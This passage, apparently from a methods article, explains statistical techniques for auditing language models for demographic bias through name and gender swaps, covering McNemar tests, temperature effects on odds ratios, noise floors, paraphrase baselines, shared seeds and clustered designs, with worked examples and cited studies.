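- log-odds under A = (αᵢ + β)/T
- odds ratio = e^(β/T)

Take β = 0.2 and an application with a 26.9% chance of acceptance under B at T = 1:

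| Temperature | Chance under B | Chance under A | Odds ratio | Chance of a discordant pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 31.0% | 1.22 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 16.8% | 1.49 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 0.034% | 7.39 | 0.04% |

The model and the name are the same in every row, but the odds ratio rises sixfold while discordant pairs almost disappear. An odds ratio of 7.39 from one audit and 1.22 from another could therefore reflect the same bias, so odds ratios from different temperatures are not comparable. If β is the same for every application, an auditor can convert a ratio to its value at T = 1 by raising it to the power T. For example, a ratio of 7.39 at T = 0.1 converts to 7.39^0.1 = 1.22.

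*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out that changing the temperature never changes which answer is most probable. At T = 0 the software always picks that answer, so the model is a cut-off model with the log-odds as its score and zero as its cut-off. *Lev-3B* (2026) notes that temperature can change decisions at any probability cut-off other than 50%. For example, a lender that requires an 80% probability of repayment could approve different people at different temperatures, even without sampling.

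Setting the temperature to zero also conceals borderline cases. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) had language models fill in a depression questionnaire as simulated patients. At default settings, between 20% and 80% of the answers fell on one side of the treatment threshold in 15 of 48 combinations of model and patient group. At temperature 0, all of the answers from each of those combinations fell on one side.

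Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, provide some evidence for the formula and show one way it can fail. They studied LLaDA, a model that fills in words out of order, and compared how often its stories had a female protagonist with the probability it assigned to one. On the log-odds scale, the slope between the two fell roughly as 1/T, where T is the temperature, but only when the software chose which position to fill without regard to the word it had drawn there. Under LLaDA's default method, which keeps the most probable of the drawn words first and so favours the likelier gender, the slope stayed above 1.4 at every temperature tested.

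The formula also stops applying when a model writes out sampled reasoning before it decides. Suppose a model describes an applicant as "strong" or "weak" with equal probability, regardless of the name. Under version B, the log-odds of acceptance are +3 after "strong" and −3 after "weak", and version A adds 0.2 to both. At T = 1, the overall chance of acceptance is 50.0% under B and 50.9% under A, an odds ratio of 1.04. At T = 0.1, the description practically determines the decision, and the odds ratio is 1.00, whereas the formula gives 7.39. In a real model, the name could also influence the reasoning, and the ratio could then rise or fall.

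Majority voting changes the odds ratio too. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that voting over several runs amplifies differences in probability near 50% and shrinks them when the action is rare. If the chance of an action is 5% under A and 4% under B, taking the majority of five runs reduces the gap from 1 percentage point to 0.06 but raises the odds ratio from 1.26 to 1.92. This may partly explain why *DIF* (2025), a benchmark of implicit bias that took the most common of three answers, found no clear pattern across temperatures.

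Auditors cannot always use the same settings for every model. For example, three of the language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested do not let users set the temperature. Auditors should therefore report the temperature, whether the model reasoned before deciding, and how many runs produced each decision.

### When opposite effects cancel

The odds ratio can also miss a large effect. Suppose an auditor swaps male names (version A) for female ones in 500 applications for engineering jobs and 500 for nursing jobs:

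| Job | b | c | Discordant-pair rate | b/c | Net difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 60 | 15 | 15% | 4.0 | 9 |
| Nursing | 15 | 60 | 15% | 0.25 | −9 |
| Both | 75 | 75 | 15% | 1.0 | 0 |

The model favours men for engineering and women for nursing, but neither preference appears in the overall odds ratio or net difference. The discordant-pair rate of 15% is the only sign of a possible problem, and noise could produce the same rate.

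Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated this problem with 300 cases. When the swap raised the probability of an action by 10 points in every case, 12.2% of pairs were discordant and the exact McNemar test was significant in 94% of simulations. When the swap raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, almost as many pairs were discordant (11.7%), but the test was significant in only 5% of simulations.

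An auditor can check for cancellation by splitting the discordant pairs by job, age or another characteristic chosen in advance, and testing whether the share that favours A differs between groups. In the hiring example, the shares are 80% and 20%, and an ordinary chi-squared test on the 150 discordant pairs gives a statistic of 54, far larger than chance alone would be likely to produce. In the triage audit, GPT-4.1-Nano's overall odds ratio of 1.11 was not clearly different from 1. By age, it was 0.80 for patients under 45, 1.16 for those aged 45 to 64 and 1.68 for older patients. The discordant-pair rate did not reveal this reversal, because it stayed between 9.4% and 10.8% in all three groups.

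Splitting the pairs by which version was the original also helps separate the effect of editing from the effect of gender. When Guerra-Adames and colleagues changed only the gendered wording in the French notes, the edited version tended to get the more urgent rating whichever way the gender was changed. The net shift was 10.3 points for notes changed from male to female and 12.3 points for notes changed from female to male. Pooled over all the notes, these shifts leave a difference between the sexes of only about 0.2 points. The large shifts came from the editing, and an auditor who had edited only male notes would have mistaken this effect for a strong preference for women.

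If no recorded characteristic separates the cases that favour A from those that favour B, the auditor can run both versions of each case many times and compare each case's two acceptance rates. If the model's token probabilities are available, comparing those instead takes fewer runs. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, measures based on these probabilities detected moderate effects that the flip rate usually missed.

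### Why both counts belong in the results

The rate measures how often changing the name changes the outcome, and the odds ratio measures how strongly those changes favour one version. If an auditor reports b, c and n, readers can calculate both, along with the net difference, the p-value and the confidence intervals. Counts can also be added across groups. In the hiring example, this gives an odds ratio of 1.0, whereas averaging the two ratios would give 2.1.

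Counts can also show where a bias is concentrated. Young and Matthews report that, for patients with chest pain, DeepSeek rated the female version less urgent in 91 pairs and the male version less urgent in 10. Those 101 pairs make up about 9% of all the ratings that changed with the swap, but about a fifth of the model's net difference between men and women.

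## How much disagreement would appear without the swap?

In the running example, swapping the names changes 24 of 1,000 decisions. Running version B twice, with no swap, could change just as many. An earlier section reproduced this table with a pool of applications that included 48 borderline ones, each with a 50% chance of acceptance under name B and a 75% chance under name A. The rest get the same decision practically every time. Two independent runs of a borderline application under name B disagree half the time, which gives about 24 discordant pairs. These would split about 12 to 12, compared with 18 to 6 for the swap.

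Paired predictions can disagree because of random variation between runs, which has nothing to do with the name. An auditor can measure this variation by running the same input twice, and the resulting discordant-pair rate is called the instability floor. Predictions can also disagree because a counterfactual swap changes the wording, and a model may answer a rephrased sentence differently even if the meaning stays the same. An auditor can measure this sensitivity by making an edit that should not matter, such as a paraphrase, which gives the benign-edit baseline.

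### The floor plus δ²

Bellibatlu and colleagues worked out how the instability floor enters the discordant-pair rate. Take a case with probability r of a favourable decision under version A and probability p under version B. If all runs are independent:

- discordant-pair rate with the swap = r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)
- instability floor under A = 2r(1 − r)
- instability floor under B = 2p(1 − p)

The average of the two floors is r(1 − r) + p(1 − p). Subtracting this from the first line leaves r² + p² − 2rp, which is (r − p)². With δ for the change in probability, r − p, the result is

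discordant-pair rate = average of the two floors + δ².

| Chance under B | Chance under A | Floor under B | Floor under A | δ² | Discordant-pair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 1% | 46% |
| 80% | 90% | 32% | 18% | 1% | 26% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 37.5% | 6.25% | 50% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The effect δ is squared, so a shift of 10 percentage points adds only 1 percentage point to the discordant-pair rate. In an audit of many cases, the rate exceeds the average floor by the average of δ². Only a deterministic model, as in the last row, has no floor, so every change in its decisions comes from the edit.

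Comparing the discordant-pair rate with only one version's floor can be misleading. In the second row, the swap raises the chance of acceptance from 80% to 90%, but the discordant-pair rate is 26%, below version B's floor of 32%. An auditor who measured only that floor would conclude that changing the name made the decisions more stable. The rate minus version B's floor is δ(1 − 2p), which is negative whenever a swap raises a probability already above one half.

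### Why a rate at the floor does not clear a model

Suppose all 1,000 applications are like the first row of the table, with a 30% chance of acceptance under name B and a 40% chance under name A. Name A gets about 100 more acceptances than name B, which is a serious bias. The discordant-pair rate is 46%, compared with 45% from noise alone, and its margin of error with 1,000 pairs is about 3 points. An auditor who compared only these two rates would miss the bias.

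On average, 280 of the discordant applications succeed only under A and 180 only under B, and the McNemar test of this difference gives a p-value of about three in a million.

Noise makes a real effect harder for that test to detect, but it does not produce extra false alarms. If the name has no effect, an application has the same chance of acceptance, p, under both versions, so an A-only result and a B-only result each have probability p(1 − p). Each discordant pair is therefore equally likely to be A-only or B-only, even if p differs between applications and makes some far noisier than others. So the exact test needs only one run per version and no estimate of the floor, provided that the cases are independent.

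In the simulation by Bellibatlu and colleagues described earlier, the exact McNemar test nearly always detected a 10-point shift in 300 cases, even though the floors alone accounted for 11.5 points of the 12.2% discordant-pair rate.

Claims about individual cases still require repeated runs. If an applicant succeeds under name A and fails under name B in a single pair of runs, the difference could be due to the name or to chance.

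### How large are the floors?

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured instability in an AI agent that works through a patient's case in stages, from triage to paperwork. They wrote sixteen imaginary cases, ran each ten times with the same input, and compared every pair of runs on six yes/no outcomes, such as whether to admit the patient or prescribe an opioid. Ten runs give 45 pairs per case, so there were 4,320 comparisons for the main model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The two runs disagreed in 374 of them, which puts the floor for disagreement without a swap at 8.7%.

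Five other models had floors between 2.5% and 23.7%. The researchers also ran the four models on their own computer at temperature 0.

| Model | Floor at default settings (95% interval) | Floor at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% (0.4% to 5.5%) | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% (3.7% to 9.6%) | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% (5.6% to 11.7%) | Not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% (6.8% to 12.6%) | 0% |
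| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% (18.1% to 24.8%) | 0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% (19.4% to 28.4%) | 2.7% |

The smallest and largest floors belong to two models of nearly the same size, with 4 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. An auditor therefore can't use one model's floor for another of similar size. The models' default settings also differed, which may explain some of the spread.

A single figure per model also hides differences between outcomes and between cases. Claude Haiku 4.5's floor was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances. The prompt gave no criteria for such caution, so part of that instability may come from a vague question. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and outcome, so the disagreements were confined to the other 21. With only sixteen cases, one or two borderline ones can change the estimate substantially.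 An earlier measurement on four cases gave 13.6%.

Temperature 0 does not guarantee a floor of zero. A seventh model, gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers ran through a commercial service, had a floor of 10.0% at temperature 1 and 2.4% at temperature 0. Such services usually process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round each sum, a different order can slightly change the result, which can change the model's answer when two options are nearly tied. Also, if the deployed system samples its answers, a temperature-0 audit tests a different system from the one people will use.

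Taking a majority vote over several runs lowers the floor but does not remove it. With five runs per vote, Claude Haiku 4.5's floor fell from 8.7% to 5.3%, a reduction of 39% with an interval of 18% to 64%. Voting works well when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If an action has a 10% chance on each run, two single runs disagree 18% of the time and two five-run votes only 1.7% of the time. If the chance is exactly 50%, two votes disagree half the time however many runs go into each.

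### How noise pulls the odds ratio towards 1

Noise that splits evenly between b and c leaves their expected difference unchanged but brings their ratio closer to 1. Suppose a name changes the decision in 1% of cases, always in favour of A, and instability in the other cases adds 8.7 percentage points to the discordant-pair rate. Without the noise, c would be zero and b/c would be infinite. With it, b and c each gain 4.35 points, so b/c is 5.35/4.35, or about 1.23.

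The following table gives the expected counts in 1,000 cases for the same 1% effect at several floors, with p-values from the asymptotic McNemar test:

| Instability floor | b | c | b/c | Net difference (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | Infinite | 1.0 | 0.002 |
| 2.5% | 22.5 | 12.5 | 1.80 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| 8.7% | 53.5 | 43.5 | 1.23 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| 23.7% | 128.5 | 118.5 | 1.08 | 1.0 | 0.52 |

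The name has the same effect in every row. Two models with odds ratios of 1.80 and 1.08 could therefore be equally biased and differ only in noise. The net difference avoids this problem because its expected value is the average of δ regardless of the floor, although noise widens its confidence interval.

Subtracting the noise from both counts can't correct the odds ratio in the running example, because it makes one count negative. The noise floors in the example's pool of applications are 24 discordant pairs under name B and 18 under name A, an average of 21. Subtracting half of that average from each count would leave b = 7.5 and c = −4.5.

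The subtraction fails because the noise and the effect occur in the same 48 applications. An odds ratio can be estimated only because the model's decisions on these applications are random, and 18/6 gives the correct value of 3. Dilution occurs when the noise comes from cases that the name does not affect, or from something unrelated to the decision, such as software that misreads some answers. An auditor can't tell from the two counts alone which situation applies, so a ratio close to 1 from a noisy model is weak evidence that the name has little effect on any application.

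### Comparing the swap with a paraphrase

Bellibatlu and colleagues found the second source of disagreement by accident. In a small pilot, they compared decisions on two supposedly identical inputs, and five of 24 differed. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed six decisions, which would have looked like bias without the first comparison. They then discovered that the inputs had not been identical, because a model had declined one request and the version they sent instead contained extra wording. The five differences could reflect that wording as well as chance.

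Yang and colleagues took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The patient's gender should not matter in any of the 919. They swapped the gendered words and recorded how often the answer changed. For comparison, they had another language model paraphrase one sentence of each original question.

| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | p-value |
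|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70B | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

An auditor who reported only the smaller model's 14.9% would have blamed gender for changes that a harmless edit produces almost as often. The larger model responded to gender slightly more often than to a paraphrase, by 1.4 points. That excess is much less alarming than the raw 7.4%, but it shows that the result in the first row does not hold for every model.

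A fair baseline changes about as much text as the swap does. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased medical cases so that 60% of tokens changed instead of 5%, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer more often. On whether the patient could manage at home, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14%. A baseline that rewrites whole paragraphs would understate the effect of swapping one pronoun.

To match the sizes, they measured the share of tokens that each swap altered and asked for a paraphrase that altered the same share, to within half a percentage point. The paraphrasing model had up to 50 attempts. If none was close enough, they normally used the nearest one that altered fewer tokens. In one short case, the gender swap altered one of 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense".

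### What survives the comparison

Yang and colleagues then applied this baseline to MedPerturb, a benchmark that Gourabathina and colleagues had used to argue that gender and writing style influence language models more than human experts. It contains 100 medical cases, each with three yes/no questions about the care the patient needs. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hesitant language or added colourful language. Testing each edit on each question, with two Llama models and five ways of measuring change, made 120 tests. Only five remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and all five involved colourful language and the smaller model, so neither gender edit produced a significant result.

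Run-to-run noise would have been a much weaker baseline than paraphrasing. In a separate analysis, the researchers ran each prompt ten times and tested whether an edit changed the answers more than repetition did. The edit did in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, including two with a gender swap. Twelve of those 14 were not significant against the paraphrase baseline. The two analyses used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain all of the difference.

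These results do not rule out a small effect of gender, which the tests could easily miss with 100 cases and a significance threshold of about 0.004. A paraphrase may also slightly change the meaning of a medical case, which would make the baseline disagreement too high. Matching was difficult for larger edits. When an edit changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 43 of 196 baselines came within half a point of the target, compared with 196 of 200 for the gender edits.

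The method detects strong effects. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, 87% of the smaller model's answers changed, 84 percentage points more than with a paraphrase.

### Measuring probabilities instead of answers

Most of the five measures, like the discordant-pair rate, use only the final answers. Two of them use the probabilities behind the answers and can therefore detect shifts that change no decision. The simpler is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities P(k) that a model gives each answer k before an edit with the probabilities Q(k) afterwards:

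KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log[P(k)/Q(k)].

It is zero when the probabilities are identical, but it has no upper limit, and exchanging P and Q changes its value. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each set of probabilities with their average, M:

JSD = ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the model's answer probabilities before and after an edit ranges from 0 to 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms. If an edit lowers the probability of a yes from 95% to 85%, the most probable answer is still yes, but the JSD is 0.021. An auditor calculates the JSD for each case, once for the swap and once for the paraphrase, and tests whether the swap's values are larger on average.

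The two divergences are most useful when nearly every answer is the same. On one MedPerturb question, Llama 3.1 8B answered yes in 99 of 100 cases, leaving few decisions for an edit to change. In simulations based on those answers, the divergences still detected the effects that Yang and colleagues had added, while two measures of agreement between the yes/no answers never did. However, auditors can only calculate the divergences from token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

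Neither divergence has a direction, so Yang and colleagues used a regression to test for gender bias in the experiment with professors and nurses. They changed half of the 4,472 biographies from male to female and half from female to male, coded the two directions as +1 and −1, and estimated how the log-odds of "professor" shifted with direction. Any general effect of editing appears equally in both halves and cancels out. The drop of about 0.5 for female versions, described earlier for Qwen3-32B, also appeared in Qwen3-8B, with a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰ for both. In a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the 8B model no longer changed significantly more answers than the paraphrase baseline (p = 0.093), but the regression result was as clear as before.

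This makes another of their results harder to interpret. On DiscrimEval, a set of yes/no decisions about people, describing a person as Black instead of white raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Neither this change nor any of 13 others in race, gender or age was significant against the paraphrase baseline. But these tests compared only the size of the changes in the answers, not their direction. Paraphrases could change individual answers just as much but raise some and lower others, leaving the average almost the same. A test for bias in one direction would have to compare the average signed shifts.

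### When harmless edits push one way

The effects of harmless edits don't always cancel. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added spelling mistakes and other noise to text that language models were judging for social bias. The edits left the content words in place and were meant to preserve the meaning. Each of the 3,822 passages was a response to a question, such as which of two workers lacked stamina, and the model had to decide whether the passage pointed to one person, the other or neither.

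With typing errors in about 30% of words, most changed verdicts moved away from neutral in three of the four judges:

| Judge | Neutral to naming a person | Naming a person to neutral | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 | 120 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 1.3 |

Sampling noise cannot explain the first three rows, because those models always chose their most probable answer. Llama's ratio also isn't explained by it having more neutral verdicts that could change. Llama was originally neutral on 55% of the passages. The typing errors turned about 11% of those verdicts into a choice of one person, while only about 0.1% of the other verdicts became neutral. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must understand the whole passage to give a neutral verdict, but can name someone after reading only a few legible words. They did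 not check whether the judges named the person whom the stereotype targets, so "fabricated bias" here means only an unsupported choice of one person.

An edit unrelated to identity can produce a ratio of 120, which matters when interpreting a swap test. The McNemar test allows for noise between runs because that noise favours neither version. It does not account for the effect of editing if version B is always an edited copy of version A, as happened with the French triage notes.

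Auditors can avoid this by using the same template to fill in the name in both versions, or by editing half of the cases in each direction. They should also report b and c for the benign edit, not just its discordant-pair rate, because an even split there would make a lopsided split under the swap far more convincing evidence of bias.

### What a shared seed does

Some auditors try to remove the noise between runs by giving both versions the same seed, the number that starts a random number generator. The same seed produces the same sequence of random numbers. People who run simulations have long used this technique, and *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes it as a standard way to reduce random variation when comparing two scenarios.

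The simple software described earlier accepts an application if a random number is below the application's chance of acceptance. If the decisions under A and B use separate random numbers, an application with a 40% chance under A and a 30% chance under B gives a discordant pair 46% of the time. If they share a number, the decisions differ only when it falls between 0.3 and 0.4, which happens 10% of the time. Sharing the number lowers the discordant-pair rate from the average floor plus δ² to the size of δ.

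Applied to the 48 borderline applications in the running example, with a fresh number for each one, this gives the following expected results:

| Random numbers | b | c | Discordant-pair rate | Net difference (points) | b/c | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for A and B | 18 | 6 | 2.4% | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.023 |
| Shared by A and B | 12 | 0 | 1.2% | 1.2 | Infinite | 0.0005 |

The shared random numbers remove six pairs from each of the discordant counts, b and c, so the net difference stays the same and the evidence becomes much stronger. An auditor who pairs on the seed should report the net difference, because b/c no longer estimates an odds ratio.

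In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) show that when two models answer the same prompts, sharing random numbers between them leaves each model's success rate unchanged and alters only which answers occur together. Sharing reduces the variance of the difference between the two scores by twice their covariance, so it helps when the models tend to succeed and fail together. The paper proves that sharing always helps for one-token answers with two options under a common type of sampling. In the experiments, it reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%. The same algebra applies to one model that answers two versions of a prompt.

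Each application should have its own seed. If an auditor used a single seed for the whole running example, and the software worked as described above, one random number would decide all 48 borderline cases, so either all the pairs would be discordant or none would. The McNemar test would wrongly treat them as independent.

Sharing a seed is also less effective when the model writes more than one token, because once the two responses diverge, the same random numbers apply to different choices. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the same seed may not be enough even at the start if the two inputs differ in length. If the shared seed does not make the outcomes similar, the comparison is no more precise than one with separate seeds, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) points out for economic simulations.

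A shared seed also makes the usual instability floor the wrong comparison. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, calculated the rates both ways. This table gives the share of pairs in which a model's decision to recommend a strong opioid changed:

| Model | Same patient, different seeds (floor) | Different race or sex, same seed | Different race or sex, different seeds |
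|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.9% | 5.7% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.2% | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 17.1% | 7.6% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% |

For Gemma, the fair comparison is between the first and third columns, which both use different seeds and are nearly equal. The second column doesn't use different seeds, so comparing it with the first would make it look as if changing the patient's identity made Gemma's decisions three times as stable.

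In a larger set of models, the benefit of sharing a seed was much smaller. The discordant-pair rate with the same seed was typically 89% of the rate with different seeds. Half of the 22 model configurations that accepted a seed showed no benefit, including every one with reasoning switched on or set to high effort. Two other models could not be seeded because one service did not accept a seed and the other ignored it. An auditor can check whether a seed makes a model's answers repeatable by sending the same prompt and seed twice and comparing the answers, which Young and Matthews did not do.

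## What if pairs share a source, or many swaps are tested?

The tests and intervals so far treat every pair as independent, but in many audits the pairs come in clusters. An auditor may submit one résumé under several pairs of names, fill one template with different job titles, or run the same application many times. If swapping one pair of names changes the decision on a résumé, swapping a similar pair will probably change it too, so the second discordant pair adds less evidence than the first.

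### Ten pairs from one résumé

Suppose the 1,000 pairs in the running example came from 100 résumés, each submitted under ten pairs of names. If the 24 discordant pairs came from 24 different résumés, the earlier analysis would need almost no change. But suppose they came from only nine:

| Résumé | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Other 91 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
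| A-only results | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| B-only results | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Three résumés account for 15 of the 18 A-only results. Another sample of 100 résumés might contain none like them, or six. The interval has to reflect that uncertainty, so it can't be calculated as if the 1,000 pairs were independent.

A better calculation uses each résumé's net difference, which is 60 percentage points for the first résumé, 50 for the second and zero for most. These 100 numbers average 1.2 points, as before. Their standard deviation is 9.9 points, so the standard error of the average is 9.9/√100 = 0.99, and the 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 3.1 points. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.49 and an interval of 0.24 to 2.16, which is half as wide and wrongly excludes zero.

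Statisticians call the ratio of the two variances the design effect. For k pairs per case, it is 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar results from the same case are. Here the design effect is about 4.1 and ρ is about 0.34, so the 1,000 pairs provide as much information as 245 independent ones.

Real correlations can be at least this high. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) gave three models 705 dental X-rays with different race and sex labels. They measured how far each label moved a recommendation from the one given with no label. The intraclass correlations of these shifts ranged from 0.19 to 0.59, with a median of 0.47. Each racial group had two results per X-ray, so its 1,410 results held about as much information as 900 to 1,190 independent ones.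 At the median correlation, ten results per X-ray would have a design effect of 5.2.

Ignoring a shared source can also make a test more likely to miss a real difference. When Saravi and colleagues compared racial groups, every X-ray appeared in every group, so differences between X-rays cancelled out, as they do in any paired design. Using a mixed model, they found that GPT-5.4 recommended slightly more invasive treatment for Hispanic than for White patients, a difference that was missed by a test that treated all the results as independent.

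When each application is run several times, the ordinary McNemar test keeps its false-alarm rate if the runs are independent and the name has no effect on any application, because each discordant pair is then equally likely to go either way. The test gives too many false alarms if the name helps some applications and hurts others but has no effect on average. Its intervals also describe only the applications tested, not new ones. At temperature 0, repeated runs may be copies, which add no evidence. Copying the running example ten times would change the discordant counts from 18 and 6 to 180 and 60 and lower the p-value to about 10⁻¹⁴.

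### Analysing cases instead of pairs

The simplest remedy is to summarise each case once. In the example, six résumés favour A and three favour B, and a sign test on these nine gives p = 0.51. The sign test ignores the size of each difference. A permutation test takes size into account and exchanges the labels A and B in all of a résumé's pairs together. Nine résumés allow 512 combinations of exchanges, and 142 of them give a net difference of at least 12 in either direction, so p = 0.28. Both tests suit audits with few cases because neither relies on a large-sample formula.

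Durkalski and colleagues proposed a clustered version of the McNemar test in 2003. If case k has nₖ pairs, of which bₖ succeed only under A and cₖ only under B, the statistic is

χ² = [Σ(bₖ − cₖ)/nₖ]² / Σ[(bₖ − cₖ)/nₖ]².

Each term is one case's net difference, so every case has the same weight however many pairs it has. With one pair per case, the formula becomes the ordinary McNemar statistic.

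| Test | Unit | p-value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary McNemar, asymptotic | Pair | 0.014 |
| Clustered McNemar | Résumé | 0.23 |
| Exchange of labels | Résumé | 0.28 |
| Sign test | Résumé | 0.51 |

Melnikova, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, used the clustered test to check whether relatives can answer for patients with a rapidly fatal cancer. Thirty-three patients and their relatives answered the same questions, so each patient supplied many pairs of answers. On smoking history, 30 of 230 pairs disagreed, and the disagreements went in one direction more often than the other (χ² = 5.57, p = 0.02).

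The statistic cannot exceed the number of cases with a non-zero difference. With three such cases, χ² is at most 3 (p = 0.08), so an auditor needs at least four for a significant result. Far more are preferable, because the chi-squared approximation is poor with so few cases.

A bootstrap over cases draws 100 résumés at random with replacement, keeps all ten pairs from each, recalculates the measure and repeats this thousands of times. It works for any measure, including the discordant-pair rate and b/c, and suits audits in which many cases have discordant pairs. This example has too few, because only three résumés have any pairs that favour B. Nearly 5% of the resamples would include none of those three, so c would be zero in them, which makes the upper limit for b/c infinite.

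Regression is more useful when an audit varies several attributes at once or has different numbers of versions per case. In their basic forms, conditional and mixed-effects logistic regression assume that the swap multiplies the odds by the same factor in every case. Résumés 1 and 7 in the example give reason to doubt this assumption. An auditor can relax it in a mixed model by adding a random slope, which lets the swap's effect vary between cases, or in a conditional model by calculating standard errors from whole cases.

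Generalised estimating equations suit questions about overall approval rates, since they give the population-average odds ratio. Their standard errors are based on the variation between cases, so they remain valid even if the analyst assumes the wrong correlation within cases, provided the number of cases is fairly large. With only ten or twenty cases, the standard errors tend to be too small, and a permutation test is safer.

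### One hundred police reports in fifteen versions

Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2025) used a clustered design in *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*. They studied whether language models could flag signs of mental illness, drug misuse, alcohol dependence or homelessness in police reports. To test for bias, they had GPT-4o rewrite each of 100 Boston reports with every combination of three sex labels (female, male, unknown) and five race labels (Asian, Black, Hispanic, White, unknown). The resulting 1,500 reports came from only 100 independent cases.

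They fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression for each combination of vulnerability, model and prompt:

log-odds of a flag = β₀ + β₁(race) + β₂(sex) + uⱼ,

where uⱼ is a random intercept for report j. It absorbs the fact that a report describing a man asleep in a doorway is likely to get a homelessness flag in all 15 versions.

The regression coefficients are log odds ratios within a report, so Relins and colleagues converted them into average marginal effects. An average marginal effect is the difference between a report's calculated probability of a flag with a given label and with "unknown", averaged over the reports. It is in percentage points, so it can be compared with a net difference.

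Comparing six labels with "unknown" for each of four vulnerabilities and five combinations of model and prompt takes 120 tests. At the 5% level, about six would be significant by chance alone. Relins and colleagues used the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/120, the next with 0.05/119 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of one or more false positives at or below 5%.

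Few effects remained significant. The largest was a 5.4-point shift for the label "Asian" when a small Llama model was used to detect alcohol dependence. GPT-4o flagged alcohol dependence 2.8 points less often for Black people than for people of unknown race. With a larger Llama model, naming any of the four races reduced homelessness flags by 2.1 to 3.4 points compared with "unknown". Most of that reduction came from stating a race at all, since the named races differed from each other by at most 1.4 points.

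Relins and colleagues call the 5.4-point shift likely negligible compared with the variation between repeated runs. That comparison understates the bias, because run-to-run variation averages out over thousands of reports and a systematic shift does not. However, the average shift would probably be smaller in a typical batch, which has far more clear negatives than the 100 reports they chose to represent all four vulnerabilities. Their regression also has no random slope, so its intervals may be too narrow to generalize to other police reports.

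### Swaps among more than two groups

Six versions of an input form 15 pairs, and an auditor has to decide which to compare. The auditor can compare every group with a fixed reference, as Relins and colleagues did, or run a single test of whether any group differs. Cochran's Q test is one such test, and it becomes the McNemar test with only two versions.

The share of cases in which the six decisions are not all the same is a misleading third option, because it rises with the number of groups even if the names don't affect the decisions. If every run has a 10% chance of a yes, two runs differ 18% of the time, while six runs are not all the same 47% of the time.

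Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found this problem in an early draft of their own paper, *AgentFairBench*. They gave models applicant and patient profiles under names suggesting six combinations of race and gender. The gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores was about 2.4 times the gap between two runs of the same input, and they took this as evidence of substantial disparity. They then proved that noise alone produces a ratio of 2.25 when scores follow a bell curve.

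For k groups and a probability π of a yes, the share of non-unanimous cases under pure noise is 1 − πᵏ − (1 − π)ᵏ, compared with 2π(1 − π) for two runs. The table gives the inflation for decisions and for the range of scores:

| Groups | Range of scores | Decisions, 50% yes | Decisions, 10% yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 1.94 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 2.00 | 3.62 |

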